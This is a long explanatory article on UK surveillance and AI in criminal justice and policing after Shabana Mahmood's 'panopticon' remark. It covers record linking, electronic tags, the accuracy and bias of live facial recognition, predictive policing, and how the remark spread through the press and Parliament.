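The action plan's most ambitious proposal is to link the records that courts, prisons and probation keep separately. A misspelt name can prevent staff from seeing that two records belong to the same person. The ministry is building the linking system with Splink, free software its own data scientists wrote. Splink compares details in two records and estimates how likely they are to describe the same person. If it misses a match, a court may sentence someone without seeing part of their history. If it makes a false match, one person's file could include an assault committed by someone else.

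Linked records are useful in themselves, but the Ministry of Justice also wants to build on them. According to its plan, a single identity for each person would, in the longer term, allow AI to "generate dynamic risk scores" and recommend support based on health, education or employment history. A dynamic score would change as new information arrived, such as a failed drug test or the loss of a job. This is the part of the plan closest to Mahmood's "ultimate vision". It would resemble the plague town's register in Foucault's account much more than Bentham's tower.

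A probation officer who learns from the same data that a client has lost his job can help by finding him training, or can treat him as a greater danger. The plan mentions both uses in one sentence but does not explain which would take priority when they conflict.

### Help for probation officers

Probation officers already use some of the plan's more modest tools. In June 2025 the ministry gave them a case-record search tool that recognises synonyms, misspellings and abbreviations. Pilots in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales tested software that records and transcribes meetings with offenders, then drafts a summary. Early results showed that the software halved the time officers spent on notes, and officers rated it 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction. The ministry said it would extend the software to all probation officers.

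The transcription and summary tools are probably the most valuable in the plan, given how short of staff the service is. An officer with more time can visit more people and follow up more alerts, so transcription software may do more for supervision than another thousand tags. But a summary can leave out a remark or get it wrong, and the next officer will rely on it. If an offender says he "could have killed" his brother over a football match, it matters whether the summary conveys his tone. Officers therefore need to check the draft while they still remember the meeting, which uses up some of the time saved.

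### How close this comes to constant observation

The tags come closest to watching people at all times, but they measure very little. A curfew tag shows whether someone is at home, an alcohol tag whether he has been drinking, and a GPS tag where he goes. A GPS tag can show that a man spent the evening in his flat, but not whether he was watching television, selling drugs or threatening his girlfriend. The prison service is developing a system that would link a victim's device to the offender's tag and raise an alarm if he came within a set distance of her, but it too would rely on location alone.

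Location data reveals more when combined with other records. In 19 police force areas, certain burglars, thieves and robbers must wear a GPS tag after leaving prison, and software compares their movements with the times and places of reported crimes. A match shows only that the wearer was nearby, so the police still need other evidence. The tool can also clear people, and the ministry estimates that it has avoided 16,000 unnecessary arrests. Of the systems in use, this one makes the fullest use of stored records, because the police can check a person's past movements against a crime that is reported later.

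Bentham's prisoner did not know whether anyone was watching, whereas someone who breaks a curfew can be fairly sure that a working tag has recorded it, but not that anyone will act. If the outcomes that officials record are typical, between one alert in twenty and one in four leads to any action. Many alerts are trivial or false, so a serious breach should be more likely to get a response, but a wearer who gets away with a few late evenings may well conclude that breaches rarely have consequences.

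A tool called "e-surveillance" is meant to narrow this gap by warning wearers almost immediately when they break a condition, so that they can go home or recharge the tag. It would also inform probation officers. Wearers would feel watched at the moment of the breach instead of hearing about it days later, and staff might have fewer alerts to chase. In spring 2026 the prototype was on hold, and the service had set no date for introducing it.

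## AI in policing: facial recognition and prediction

Tags track people whom a court, a prison or the Home Office has already picked out. But the police often need to find someone in a crowd of people who don't interest them. Live facial recognition, the policing example Mahmood gave in December 2025, lets them search that crowd automatically.

### How live facial recognition works

Before a deployment, officers choose a place and draw up a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs. The list can include suspects, people who have failed to appear in court, and people who must obey conditions, such as registered sex offenders. In London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) then park a van with cameras at the chosen place. Signs tell passers-by what is happening.

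The software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a list of numbers describing it. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives the distance between the eyes and the nose as an example of what such software uses. In modern systems, most of the numbers have no such simple meaning, because the software learns its own ways of telling people apart from huge collections of photographs.

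The software has already made a template from every photograph on the watchlist. It compares the passer-by's face with each template and calculates a similarity score. Nearby officers receive an alert only if the highest score is above a threshold the police have chosen. The alert shows the passer-by's picture beside the closest watchlist photograph.

An officer looks at the pictures and decides whether to stop the person. Officers normally ask anyone they stop for a name and check it before making an arrest. Under the Met's policy, the system immediately deletes the template of anyone who triggers no alert, and the force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours. The force can keep the ordinary video for up to 31 days.

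The cameras check everyone who comes into view against a watchlist. The system does not build up a record of where each passer-by went. It also cannot recognise a crime, so a thief who is not on the watchlist could steal a phone in front of the van without setting off an alert. Bentham's inspector, by contrast, watched what people did.

### Where the police use it

The Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in ordinary operations since 2020. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the office that briefs Parliament on science and technology.

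According to South East Londoner, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, or about one for every 3,500 faces. The number of people scanned was smaller, since someone who walks past a camera van every day is counted each time. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a statement about a court case it won in 2026, the force put its total at more than 2,100 arrests.

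Of the first 1,400 or so of these arrests, more than 1,000 led to a charge or a caution, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Over a quarter of the arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. Others have been for offences as minor as shoplifting. The figures cannot show how many of these people the police would eventually have caught without the technology.

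The Met has also tried fixed cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it attached them to lampposts and similar structures. Staff monitored them remotely while officers waited on the street. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, a slightly higher rate of one per 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met then planned to extend these cameras to the West End and Soho. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras will start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December 2026.

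Police on London's railways had much less success. They spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and led to one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At Croydon's rate, they would have made about 185 arrests. The watchlist or the difficulty of reaching someone in a moving crowd could explain the difference. So could the choice of stations, because even perfect software can't find people on the watchlist who travel by another route.

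### How often it is right

The most recent official test of a live system is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory is Britain's national measurement institute, and Corsight makes the software that Essex Police use. The test reused video from 2022, when 401 people from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras walked past police cameras in real crowds. Most of the 401 did so about ten times.

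The laboratory mixed their photographs with about 180,000 custody photographs to measure how often the software found people on the watchlist and how often it raised an alert for people who were not on it. At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software found 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 people who were not on the watchlist when the list held 18,000 photographs, and one in 57,000 when it held 1,800.

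The false-alert rate rises with the length of the watchlist because every photograph on it is another chance for a stranger to match. A rate of one in 5,700 with a list of 18,000 photographs means that a single comparison goes wrong about once in 100 million times. Even this error rate limits how many people the police can look for at once. The Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. If the police used all of them as a watchlist at the same threshold, about one innocent passer-by in seven would set off an alert. To look for nearly everybody with a record, the police would need better software or a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the people they wanted.

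Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. At the laboratory's rates, rounded, the system detects 90 per cent of the people on the watchlist and gives one false alert for every 6,000 other people. It would find 45 of the 50 and give about 17 false alerts (99,950 divided by 6,000 is 16.7), so roughly one in four of the 62 alerts would be wrong. If only five people on the watchlist had passed, the system would have found four or five of them and still given about 17 false alerts. Most alerts would then be wrong, even though the software was just as accurate.

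In practice, the Met has had far fewer false alerts. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. The laboratory's rate would have produced more than 500. The Met uses a different product, made by the Japanese company NEC, and a stricter threshold or a shorter watchlist would also reduce the number. Alerts led to 962 arrests in the same year, so at most about 1 per cent of alerts were false. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, so human checks sometimes work. But the count includes only alerts that the police realised were wrong, and they cannot be certain about an alert if the person disappears into the crowd before an officer arrives.

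The Met also cannot tell from its figures how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Only a test with volunteers can measure that, and results outside the laboratory's own testing have been much worse. University of Cambridge researchers had nearly 200 people walk past the cameras during one of Essex Police's deployments. The system correctly identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The laboratory's volunteers had walked on bright, sunny days and had been told not to look down at their phones. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, the system in the worked example would find 25 people instead of 45.

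### Ethnicity and sex

A facial recognition system can treat groups unequally by missing wanted people, or raising false alerts for innocent people, more often in some groups than in others. False alerts are usually more serious for the person concerned, because police may stop someone who has done nothing wrong.

The National Physical Laboratory found that the cameras recognised black men most often, at 94 per cent, and white men least often, at 86 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Location made slightly more difference than ethnicity and sex, with 93 per cent detected on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84 per cent on another in Oxford Street. But the Cambridge test in Essex also found that the cameras picked out black people more often. Essex Police paused their deployments as a result, and later said they believed an update to the algorithm had corrected the problem. The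 bias was in correct matches, so black people on the list were more likely to be caught than white people on it, which is a real inequality even if no innocent person is stopped.

False alerts depended heavily on the threshold. The laboratory recorded none at 61 or higher. At 50, the differences between ethnic and gender groups became statistically significant, and with 18,000 photographs the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, the level national police guidance suggests staying below. At 55, even with the full list of 180,000 photographs, only three volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a black woman and a black man. The laboratory judged the system fair at this setting because the differences were not significant, but with only three people affected, the test could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

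Forces therefore have to know which threshold suits their own software. Essex Police said they would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. But according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, a campaign group noticed that this number came from the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's product. Each company calculates similarity in its own way, so 0.6 in one product can't be compared with 0.6 in another.

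Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but how surprising the imbalance is depends on who walked past the cameras. If a quarter of the crowd were black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would happen about once in 2,400 such sets of ten. If half the crowd were black, it would happen about once in 18. The Met's reassurance therefore holds only if a very high proportion of the crowd was black. Otherwise the imbalance needs another explanation, such as the make-up of the watchlist. The laboratory notes that a list with more photographs of one group can produce more false alerts for that group.

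### Searching stored photographs

All UK police forces also use facial recognition after a crime. They take an image of a suspect from CCTV, a phone or social media and compare it with the photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, and a member of staff decides whether any of them is the suspect.

The official test of this system found much larger differences than the live tests. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that searches gave a false positive for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of black subjects. A black person's photograph was therefore about 140 times as likely as a white person's to bring up the wrong people. These rates are not comparable with those for live cameras, because this system uses different software and searches a far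 larger collection. The staff member's check should remove many of the errors, but it is hard to reject a face that a computer has just selected from millions because it resembles the suspect.

The government plans to replace the system with a new national matching service. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes the laboratory's test of the software intended for the new service.

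The Met is also testing handheld devices, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. An officer photographs a person and searches for a match on the spot. The officer chooses whom to scan, so the device affects far fewer people than a van does, but that choice is another possible source of bias.

### Predicting where crime will happen

Police use facial recognition to find people they already want, and predictive policing to try to act sooner. In January 2026 McCaffrey reported that Sir Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, which sets police standards, named "predictive analytics" as one of three major uses for AI. Forces were also testing about 100 AI projects. Many had nothing to do with prediction, since they were meant to improve efficiency as well as fight crime.

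In August 2025 the government announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which would combine data from the police, councils and social services to show where crime is likely to happen. It wants the map in operation by 2030. In its January 2026 white paper, *From Local to National*, the Home Office promises an "integrated crime mapping system", probably the same project. That system would begin with knife crime and might later include health and education data. The Home Office wants to share the map with local areas and then test ways of preventing crime in the worst places.

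Crime clusters, so a map of past offences can be a reasonable guide to future ones. But police records partly reflect where the police have been, so a map based on them can reinforce its own mistakes, as the prisons' violence predictor can. Suppose 100 drug offences happen each month in each of two streets. Officers patrol the first street and record 30 offences there, but learn of only 10 in the second. On a map based on these records, the first street looks three times as bad, so the patrol returns there.

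The problem is smaller for crimes that victims report, such as burglary. Health data could help with knife crime, because hospitals treat stab wounds whether or not a police officer was nearby. School records are more worrying because they can be linked to named children, though exclusions may be a useful warning sign across a whole district.

A map of places has an advantage over a list of people because the police can respond to it without treating anyone as a suspect. They can put more officers on a street, or a council can improve the lighting.

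### Ranking the most dangerous men

Marsh's "V1000" plan would use AI to identify and pursue the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls in England and Wales.

The obvious model is a smaller London scheme called V100. According to The Independent's *Met Police reveals London's 100 worst predators who target women*, the Met starts with the 35,000 offenders reported each year and ranks them using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index. The index scores each crime by the number of days in prison at which a first offender's sentence would typically start, so a crime with a five-year starting point scores 1,825. A man reported once for rape therefore ranks far above one reported for dozens of minor thefts, whereas counting reports would rank him lower.

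The ranking uses information from victims who named the men responsible. Many of these men were never convicted of what the women say they did, often because the case never reached court. A ranking limited to convictions would miss some of the worst offenders, but one based on reports includes some mistaken or unproven allegations. The Met used the list to investigate and arrest people for crimes already reported, rather than to punish them for crimes they might commit. Police Professional's *MPS using data analytics to target those who pose most risk* gives an early total of 24 convictions among the men arrested.

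Other forces rank domestic abusers by how recent, frequent and serious their reported incidents are and how vulnerable the victim is. The University of Manchester's *Police struggle to identify the riskiest domestic abuse perpetrators* criticises this method. Most of the lists contain hundreds or thousands of names, and men with very similar histories appear at the top, in the middle and at the bottom. The scoring treats incidents largely as separate events, so it can overlook a pattern that is clear in the whole record. The researchers propose assessing that record instead, which is the sort of task AI might do well.

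In 2021 inspectors asked police forces to name the individuals who posed the greatest risk to women and girls. Of the 40 they named, 34 were not already recorded as the force's most prolific repeat offenders, according to the College of Policing's *High harm high frequency domestic abuse perpetrators*. More than half had been offending against women and girls for over five years. The College's *Testing the use of advanced data analytics on large-scale police data* describes a project with Cheshire and Merseyside police and the computer company Dell to test whether data analysis can find such men in large police databases. The project began in July 2026 and is due to finish a year later.

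False positives, which the violence predictor also produces, are a much worse problem when the search covers a whole population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a population of one million are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000. The test rightly flags 900 people and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about one in twelve of the 10,890 people on the police's list is dangerous.

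The result improves if the police start with a smaller group. If all 1,000 dangerous people are among 35,000 whom somebody has reported, the same test still finds 900 of them but wrongly flags only 340 others, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are dangerous. This is a strong argument for ranking reported offenders, as the Met does, rather than searching the whole population.

However, men whom women have reported for violence resemble one another much more than they resemble the general public, so the test would probably make more mistakes among them than the example assumes. If it wrongly flagged 10 per cent instead of 1, there would be 3,400 false positives and only about one in five of the names flagged would be right. The example also leaves out dangerous men who are not among the 35,000 because their victims have never told the police. The Home Office estimates that less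 than half of crime is reported.

A fixed list of 1,000 names hides these errors without removing them, because the police would fill it with the highest-scoring men however many of them really belonged on it. Whether that matters depends largely on what the police do next, as with the prisoners flagged for violence. Reopening an old complaint against the wrong man wastes an investigator's time and is unpleasant for the man, but a court still needs evidence. Restricting his movements because of his score would be a much more serious mistake.

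### The January 2026 package

Mahmood published the white paper on 26 January 2026, nearly seven weeks after her conversation with Blair. Its technology chapter is mostly about paperwork and is much less dramatic than the panopticon remark.

The government puts the total for AI at a record £140 million over three years. The white paper lists £115 million for AI and automation, more than £26 million for a national facial recognition system, and £11.6 million for live facial recognition and its national coordination. These sums add up to about £153 million, so the categories probably overlap or cover different periods. The £115 million includes funding for a new national centre, Police.AI (later written PoliceAI). The centre opened in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, according to the government announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*.

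The centre's laboratory will build and test AI tools, a second team will help forces adopt the ones that work, and a third will oversee police AI and publish a register of the tools in use and the steps taken to check them. The centre promised a first version of the register by autumn 2026. Chief constables, who are independent of ministers in operational matters, still decide what their own forces use. The College of Policing hosts the centre for now, but the centre is due to move into the planned National Police Service. The announcement included praise from Ryan Wain, the Tony Blair Institute's director of policy and politics. The announcement of the prisons plan a year earlier had also included praise from the institute.

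The centre is focusing on evidence and administration in its first year. Up to ten forces are testing software that sorts and summarises digital evidence and helps officers work out what they must disclose to the defence. The Home Office expects all forces to have it in 2027. Other tools transcribe emergency calls, translate documents, and blur faces and private details in video. In one kidnapping case, software reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early.

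This kind of video analysis is more like the panopticon than the vans are, because it can search for what people did as well as who they are. Officers can use it in many more cases when searching 800 hours of footage takes only three hours.

The Home Office expects the centre's early work to free six million police hours a year, equal to 3,000 full-time staff. Officials multiplied the new spending by the average hours saved per pound in existing projects, which mostly redact and sort files. The estimate is weak because it assumes the new spending will save time at the same rate, although forces usually start with the easiest tasks. A footnote in the white paper calls the result "a rough approximation of magnitude".

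The Home Office funded ten facial recognition vans in 2025 and then promised 40 more, enough for at least one in every force area. The June announcement says the 40 will triple current capacity, which implies that police had about 20 units by then, including some that forces had bought themselves. The white paper says the vans will "intercept violent and sexual offenders" in high-crime areas, but the Met's arrests for shoplifting suggest a broader use. It also promises a specific legal framework, on which the government opened a consultation in December 2025.

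The Home Office also plans to link police records, much as the Ministry of Justice plans to link offenders' records. The 43 forces keep theirs in separate systems, many of which cannot exchange information. The white paper proposes a national service to connect them, a single person or body with authority over the main national databases, and a requirement for all forces to contribute to those databases. Software could then search the combined records in seconds for patterns of "offending and dangerous behaviour". This would help the police notice, for example, that the same man had attacked women in three counties. It would also let them look up, in one place, anyone who had ever reported a crime, witnessed one or come under suspicion, unless the rules kept those records apart.

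### The football match that never happened

Days before The Telegraph reported the panopticon remark, a much simpler use of AI helped to end a chief constable's career. In October 2025 West Midlands Police had advised that fans of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should not attend its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November, and a local safety committee banned them. The force's evidence that the fans were dangerous included a description of a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place.

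The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he admitted that it came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Such assistants answer by generating plausible text, and they sometimes describe events that never happened as confidently as real ones.

The invented match was only one of the problems with the police's case. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. This may explain why nobody checked the claim, which a list of West Ham's results would have quickly disproved. Mahmood told the House of Commons on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford. She had no power to dismiss him, though her white paper later proposed restoring that power to home secretaries. Guildford retired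 on 16 January.

Facial recognition vans have official tests, a match threshold, and an officer who compares two pictures before anyone acts. The West Midlands error was not caught because Copilot, an ordinary office program, had none of these safeguards. The new register might have listed Copilot as an approved tool, but it would not have shown the committee which sentence in the police's report Copilot had written.

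## How the remark became news and what the government said it meant

Mahmood made the remark on 10 December 2025. The Telegraph published it on 18 January 2026, two days after Guildford retired and eight days before her white paper. AI in policing was by then an awkward subject for her. The Telegraph reported that the West Midlands affair had undermined public confidence in officers' use of the technology, according to Naked Capitalism. She responded to the affair by telling MPs that AI was an "incredibly powerful tool" which the police should use. But she said it needed regulating in a way that was "always accurate", a standard that none of the systems the police use could meet.

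### Why nobody reported it in December

Fewer political journalists may have heard the remark than its setting suggests. Maddox noted from the hotel across the road that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was hosting Westminster's political reporters in Downing Street at the same time. Those who went to Blair's party instead mostly wanted a story about the Labour leadership. Ryan Wain of the Tony Blair Institute, who introduced the two speakers, joked that he kept hearing the word "leadership" in the room.

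LabourList gave Mahmood's hint about the police white paper its own heading, so its reporter was interested in policing but still left out the panopticon remark. Enthusiasm for AI was hardly news at an event run by Blair's institute. The remark was also easy to skip because it described an old ambition for a department she had left, particularly on an evening when she told her critics she refused to lose.

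Mahmood's remark had become more newsworthy by mid-January, because the white paper was days away and Sir Andy Marsh of the College of Policing had told The Telegraph about his plans for predictive analytics. The newspaper's quotation of the remark runs to four sentences and keeps conversational words such as "frankly", so somebody probably had a recording or very good shorthand notes.

### How the remark spread

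The Telegraph ran the quotation under headlines that compared the police plans to *Minority Report*, according to *Shabana Mahmood and the Last Argument of Power*. Its readers therefore saw a remark about Mahmood's old department in an article about her new one. The newspaper separately mentioned her proposal for "virtual prisons" as justice secretary and the national rollout of live facial recognition that she had announced since, but anyone who copied only the quotation left out that distinction.

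| Date | Who | What they published or said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Eaton, LabourList, Maddox, Rentoul | Accounts of the event without the remark |
| 18 January 2026 | The Telegraph | The quotation, beside plans for predictive policing |
| 19 January | The National (a Scottish newspaper), McCaffrey for GB News, social media users | The first repeats |
| 20 January | Baroness Fox, Baroness Chakrabarti, Lord Katz | The exchange in the House of Lords |
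| 21 January | Scottish Legal News, UnHerd, The Spectator Australia | A report of the Lords exchange, and opinion pieces |
| 22 January | The Libertarian Alliance and other bloggers | Essays presenting the remark as government intent |
| 26 January | Mahmood | The police white paper |

Several writers shortened the quotation in ways that made it sound broader. Baroness Fox, speaking in the Lords, left out Mahmood's previous job. Liberal England's *Shabana Mahmood shares her vision of total state surveillance* (2026), a blog post written two days later, also left it out and introduced the quotation in almost exactly Fox's words. The blogger probably copied her speech, or both of them copied the same article. Naked Capitalism's opening quotation kept "When I was in justice" but replaced "for that part of the criminal justice system" with an ellipsis, which removed the limit on what the vision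 covered.

*Labour, Blair, and the Return of the Panopticon*, published by the Scottish think tank Common Weal, changed one word of Mahmood's remark. She had said that the eyes of the state "can be on you", but Common Weal printed "to be on you", which turns a possibility into constant watching. Common Weal was otherwise more careful than most. It said that she was not outlining a policy and treated the remark as evidence of how she thinks.

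Other writers kept her words but changed what they referred to. Within a day, McCaffrey reported that Mahmood's aim "is" to have the eyes of the state on people, and gave this as an aim of the coming white paper. This presented a past ambition for prisons or probation as a current plan for the police. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* described her ambition as using technologies "such as AI and LFR" (live facial recognition) to achieve Bentham's vision, but Mahmood had mentioned facial recognition only in the next sentence, as an example from policing.

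### Claims that go beyond the record

The boldest claim was that the government planned to watch everybody. The journalist Jonathan Cook wrote on 22 January of a plan "to have us all under 24-hour surveillance", in a post that Naked Capitalism reproduced. Another post there, from 19 January, called the panopticon Mahmood's "dream society". Naked Capitalism's own article is less consistent, saying at one point that the government is building a system for constant surveillance of criminals, which could later expand to everyone else, and at another that governments plan to "digitally imprison us". It also connects the remark to digital identity and central bank digital currencies, neither of which Mahmood mentioned in the passage The Telegraph printed.

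All of these writers treat an old aim as a current programme. The existing systems do extend surveillance, and people may reasonably worry about where they will lead, but the evidence for that worry comes from the systems and the plans for them. The remark adds only that a minister who helped to shape them found the panopticon an attractive comparison.

Claims about her tone are even weaker. The Spectator Australia described her as "bragging", and the Libertarian Alliance stressed in its essay that she "did not hedge", but a printed quotation is poor evidence for either. Maddox, who was there, called her performance relaxed and reported that she joked that Britain would have no economic problem if people-smugglers were legitimate businessmen. She may have made the panopticon remark in the same spirit or been entirely serious.

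UnHerd also claimed that people had thought the panopticon too cruel for convicted criminals even by 19th-century standards. This makes Mahmood's choice of model look worse, but the committee that rejected the prison in 1811 objected mainly to the contractor's role.

Some commentators also saw the lack of coverage as suspicious. Naked Capitalism counted only The Telegraph and The National among mainstream newspapers that had reported the remark, and called the silence "a feature, not a bug". The count may well be right, but ordinary news judgement explains the silence well enough. The reporters who left the remark out in December were in the room and free to print it, and by January it was an old quotation that a rival had published first.

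### The exchange in the House of Lords

The government first responded publicly on 20 January, during a House of Lords debate on a different subject, police use of digital ID. The Lords were considering Amendment 415 to the Crime and Policing Bill, which would have stopped the police from demanding to see a person's digital ID or using information from it to investigate crimes. The Conservative peer Lord Davies of Gower had proposed the amendment, and Baroness Fox, who sits outside the main parties, had also signed it. Ministers had just abandoned plans to make digital ID compulsory, so both peers began by saying that the amendment was no longer really needed.

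Westminster Brief reproduces the debate from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Fox said that digital ID was part of a wider set of worries, including the national rollout of facial recognition cameras. She quoted Mahmood, wrongly dating the interview to the week before. Fox argued that digital ID could not be entirely ruled out, because Mahmood had spoken of transforming "the whole of the law and order space". She called the panopticon passage "a rather chilling declaration" and asked the minister for specific reassurance about the broad use of technology and surveillance. She ended by objecting to the eyes of the state being "on us", though Mahmood had said "on you".

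Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer who used to run the civil liberties group Liberty, spoke next. She said she had seen the quotation "doing the rounds on social media" and assumed it was "fake news", because she could not believe it came from a Labour cabinet minister, "even from a Home Secretary". In the most direct question anyone put to the government about the remark, she asked the minister to assure the House that there was no question of building a total surveillance state "or, indeed, Bentham's panopticon".

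Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, brought the debate back to digital ID. She repeated a warning from the campaign group Big Brother Watch that police searches of driving licence photographs would put most law-abiding people in a permanent digital line-up. She too asked the minister to confirm that there would be no surveillance.

Lord Katz, answering for the government, said that digital ID would be voluntary and that the police would not ask for it during a stop and search. He cited Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows law enforcement bodies to process personal data only for a specific purpose, and only where this is necessary, proportionate and not excessive. He acknowledged that Fox and Chakrabarti were worried about a surveillance state, and said that "the new digital ID will not be used for mass surveillance of the population". He did not mention Mahmood, her conversation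 with Blair or the panopticon.

Fox interrupted to ask whether digital ID was "back on", and joked that she was now getting paranoid herself. Katz said he would try to keep roughly to the amendment, because he was not sure his briefing covered all her points. He said the government was still introducing digital ID and would consult on it. Lord Davies withdrew the amendment, and nobody asked about the panopticon again.

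Scottish Legal News reported the next day that Katz had said there was no plan to introduce "mass surveillance of the population". Katz had used those words, but only about digital ID. He had not ruled out watching everyone with cameras, phone records or tags. The report therefore made the government's promise sound much broader than it was.

The passage about data protection law came closer to a general answer, since the law covers every tool the police use. A force would find it very hard to argue that recording everyone's movements was necessary and not excessive, but could argue this far more easily for a burglar wearing a tag after leaving prison. So the Act draws something like the line that Chakrabarti wanted, although Katz did not apply it to her question and a later Parliament could change it.

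He may not have been dodging the question. The quotation had been in print for only two days, he had come to discuss identity documents, and improvising about a cabinet colleague's "ultimate vision" would have been risky. But Chakrabarti's question was simple, and the government could have answered it in writing afterwards.

### The early day motion

A few MPs also took up the word in an early day motion, a short statement that MPs can sign to show support for a cause and that the Commons hardly ever debates. In the text on the UK Parliament website, they express alarm at "a surveillance framework resembling a panopticon". They describe national facial recognition as permanent mass surveillance that treats all citizens as potential suspects, and ask the government to halt the rollout of the cameras and of AI policing until Parliament has considered a new law. They also mention the policing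 reforms and proposals to curtail jury trials, which suggests that the motion dates from around the time of the white paper.

Five of the 650 MPs in the Commons signed the motion. The first six MPs to sign a motion count as its sponsors, so this one had no signatories beyond its sponsors.

The motion does not mention Mahmood or her conversation with Blair. Her remark may have suggested the comparison to a panopticon, but critics of surveillance have used the word since Foucault made it famous. The signatories were objecting to facial recognition, and would have done so even if she had never mentioned Bentham.

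### What the government said she meant

The nearest thing to an explanation came from an unnamed government source, who said that people who were not criminals would not be watched and that offenders forfeit some of their liberty. Unlike Katz, the source addressed the remark itself, and adopted the narrow reading of it. But the source's statement is also much easier to disown, because nobody can ask an anonymous source a follow-up question or hold a minister to what the source promised.

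Mahmood herself came closest to addressing the subject on 26 January, when she presented the white paper to the Commons. She assured a Labour MP that strong measures already governed how the police use data. She said the planned National Police Service would set the standards, with "a high degree of transparency", so that forces did not use AI "in a way that contravenes our collective values", according to Parallel Parliament's *Police Reform White Paper Debate* (2026). She was describing how the police would behave, and did not say whom they may watch or whether keeping an offender, or anyone else, in view at all times would contravene those values.

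The Conservative MP David Davis then asked what error rate she would accept, whether people misidentified by the technology would be compensated, and whether she would put the reforms into an Act of Parliament. He reminded her of the Post Office scandal, in which courts believed a faulty computer system over the people it wrongly implicated. His first two questions were about the system making mistakes, whereas Fox would probably be even more alarmed by a panopticon that never misidentified anyone.

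MPs have had few long sessions in which to ask Mahmood what she meant. She gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, which scrutinises her department, on 4 February. Most questions in the first part were about immigration, and the session had to end in time for Prime Minister's Questions. The transcript in the committee's *The work of the Home Office* (2026) shows that the policing part opened with the Aston Villa match and moved on to police force mergers and neighbourhood officers. When she returned on 15 September, the chair noted that it was only her second appearance and asked to see her more often.

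The coverage includes no explanation from Mahmood herself, who may have thought that discussing the remark would only prolong the story. This leaves only an anonymous answer about the panopticon, as the one answer on the record is about digital ID.

### Prisoners, offenders outside prison, or everyone

The wording allows "you" to mean prisoners. Bentham designed the panopticon for prisons, and few would dispute that the state may watch people in its own prisons. But this reading fits Mahmood's problem as justice secretary badly. She was short of cells, and watching prisoners more closely would not have freed up any. The violence predictor and phone searches she promoted do not keep anyone in view either. The source's assurance would also have been odd if she meant prisoners, though it makes sense as a reply to alarming headlines.

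Offenders serving sentences or licences outside prison are a better match. GPS tags make "at all times" fairly literal. Tagging also offered a way to release people the prisons had no room for, and The Telegraph recalled her "virtual prisons" in the same report as the quotation. The source's point that offenders forfeit liberty also fits this group best, since supervision is part of their punishment.

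Even so, the explanation does not match how tagging works today. Nearly half of the people on tags or similar devices are on bail, many of them awaiting trial, and someone on immigration bail need not have committed any crime. If "non-criminals" means people without a conviction, the state already tracks thousands of them. The source may have meant only the general public, or may have forgotten about bail. A promise that covered everyone without a conviction would require the government to remove many tags.

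The source also said that offenders forfeit "some" liberty, without saying how much. A curfew tag keeps offenders at home in the evening. The risk scores in the Ministry of Justice's AI plan might also draw on information about their health, education and work, and a court that ordered a curfew has not necessarily considered whether they should give up privacy in those areas.

The third possibility, that Mahmood wanted the state to be able to watch everyone, has the least support in her words and contradicts the source. Existing facial recognition cameras are also far from able to do this, because they keep no record of where each passer-by goes. Watching 62 million people in England and Wales at all times would take a network that tracked and recorded their movements. Neither the white paper nor the AI plan for justice proposes one.

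But the source's assurance is hardest to apply to these cameras. The source distinguished criminals, whom the state may watch, from everybody else, whom it will leave alone. The cameras scan everyone, so they can't separate the two groups in advance, and the watchlist can include suspects whom no court has convicted. Whether the assurance is true therefore depends on whether a momentary scan counts as being watched. Fox and the five MPs who signed the motion plainly think it does, though the government would presumably disagree.

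## The objections and the replies to them

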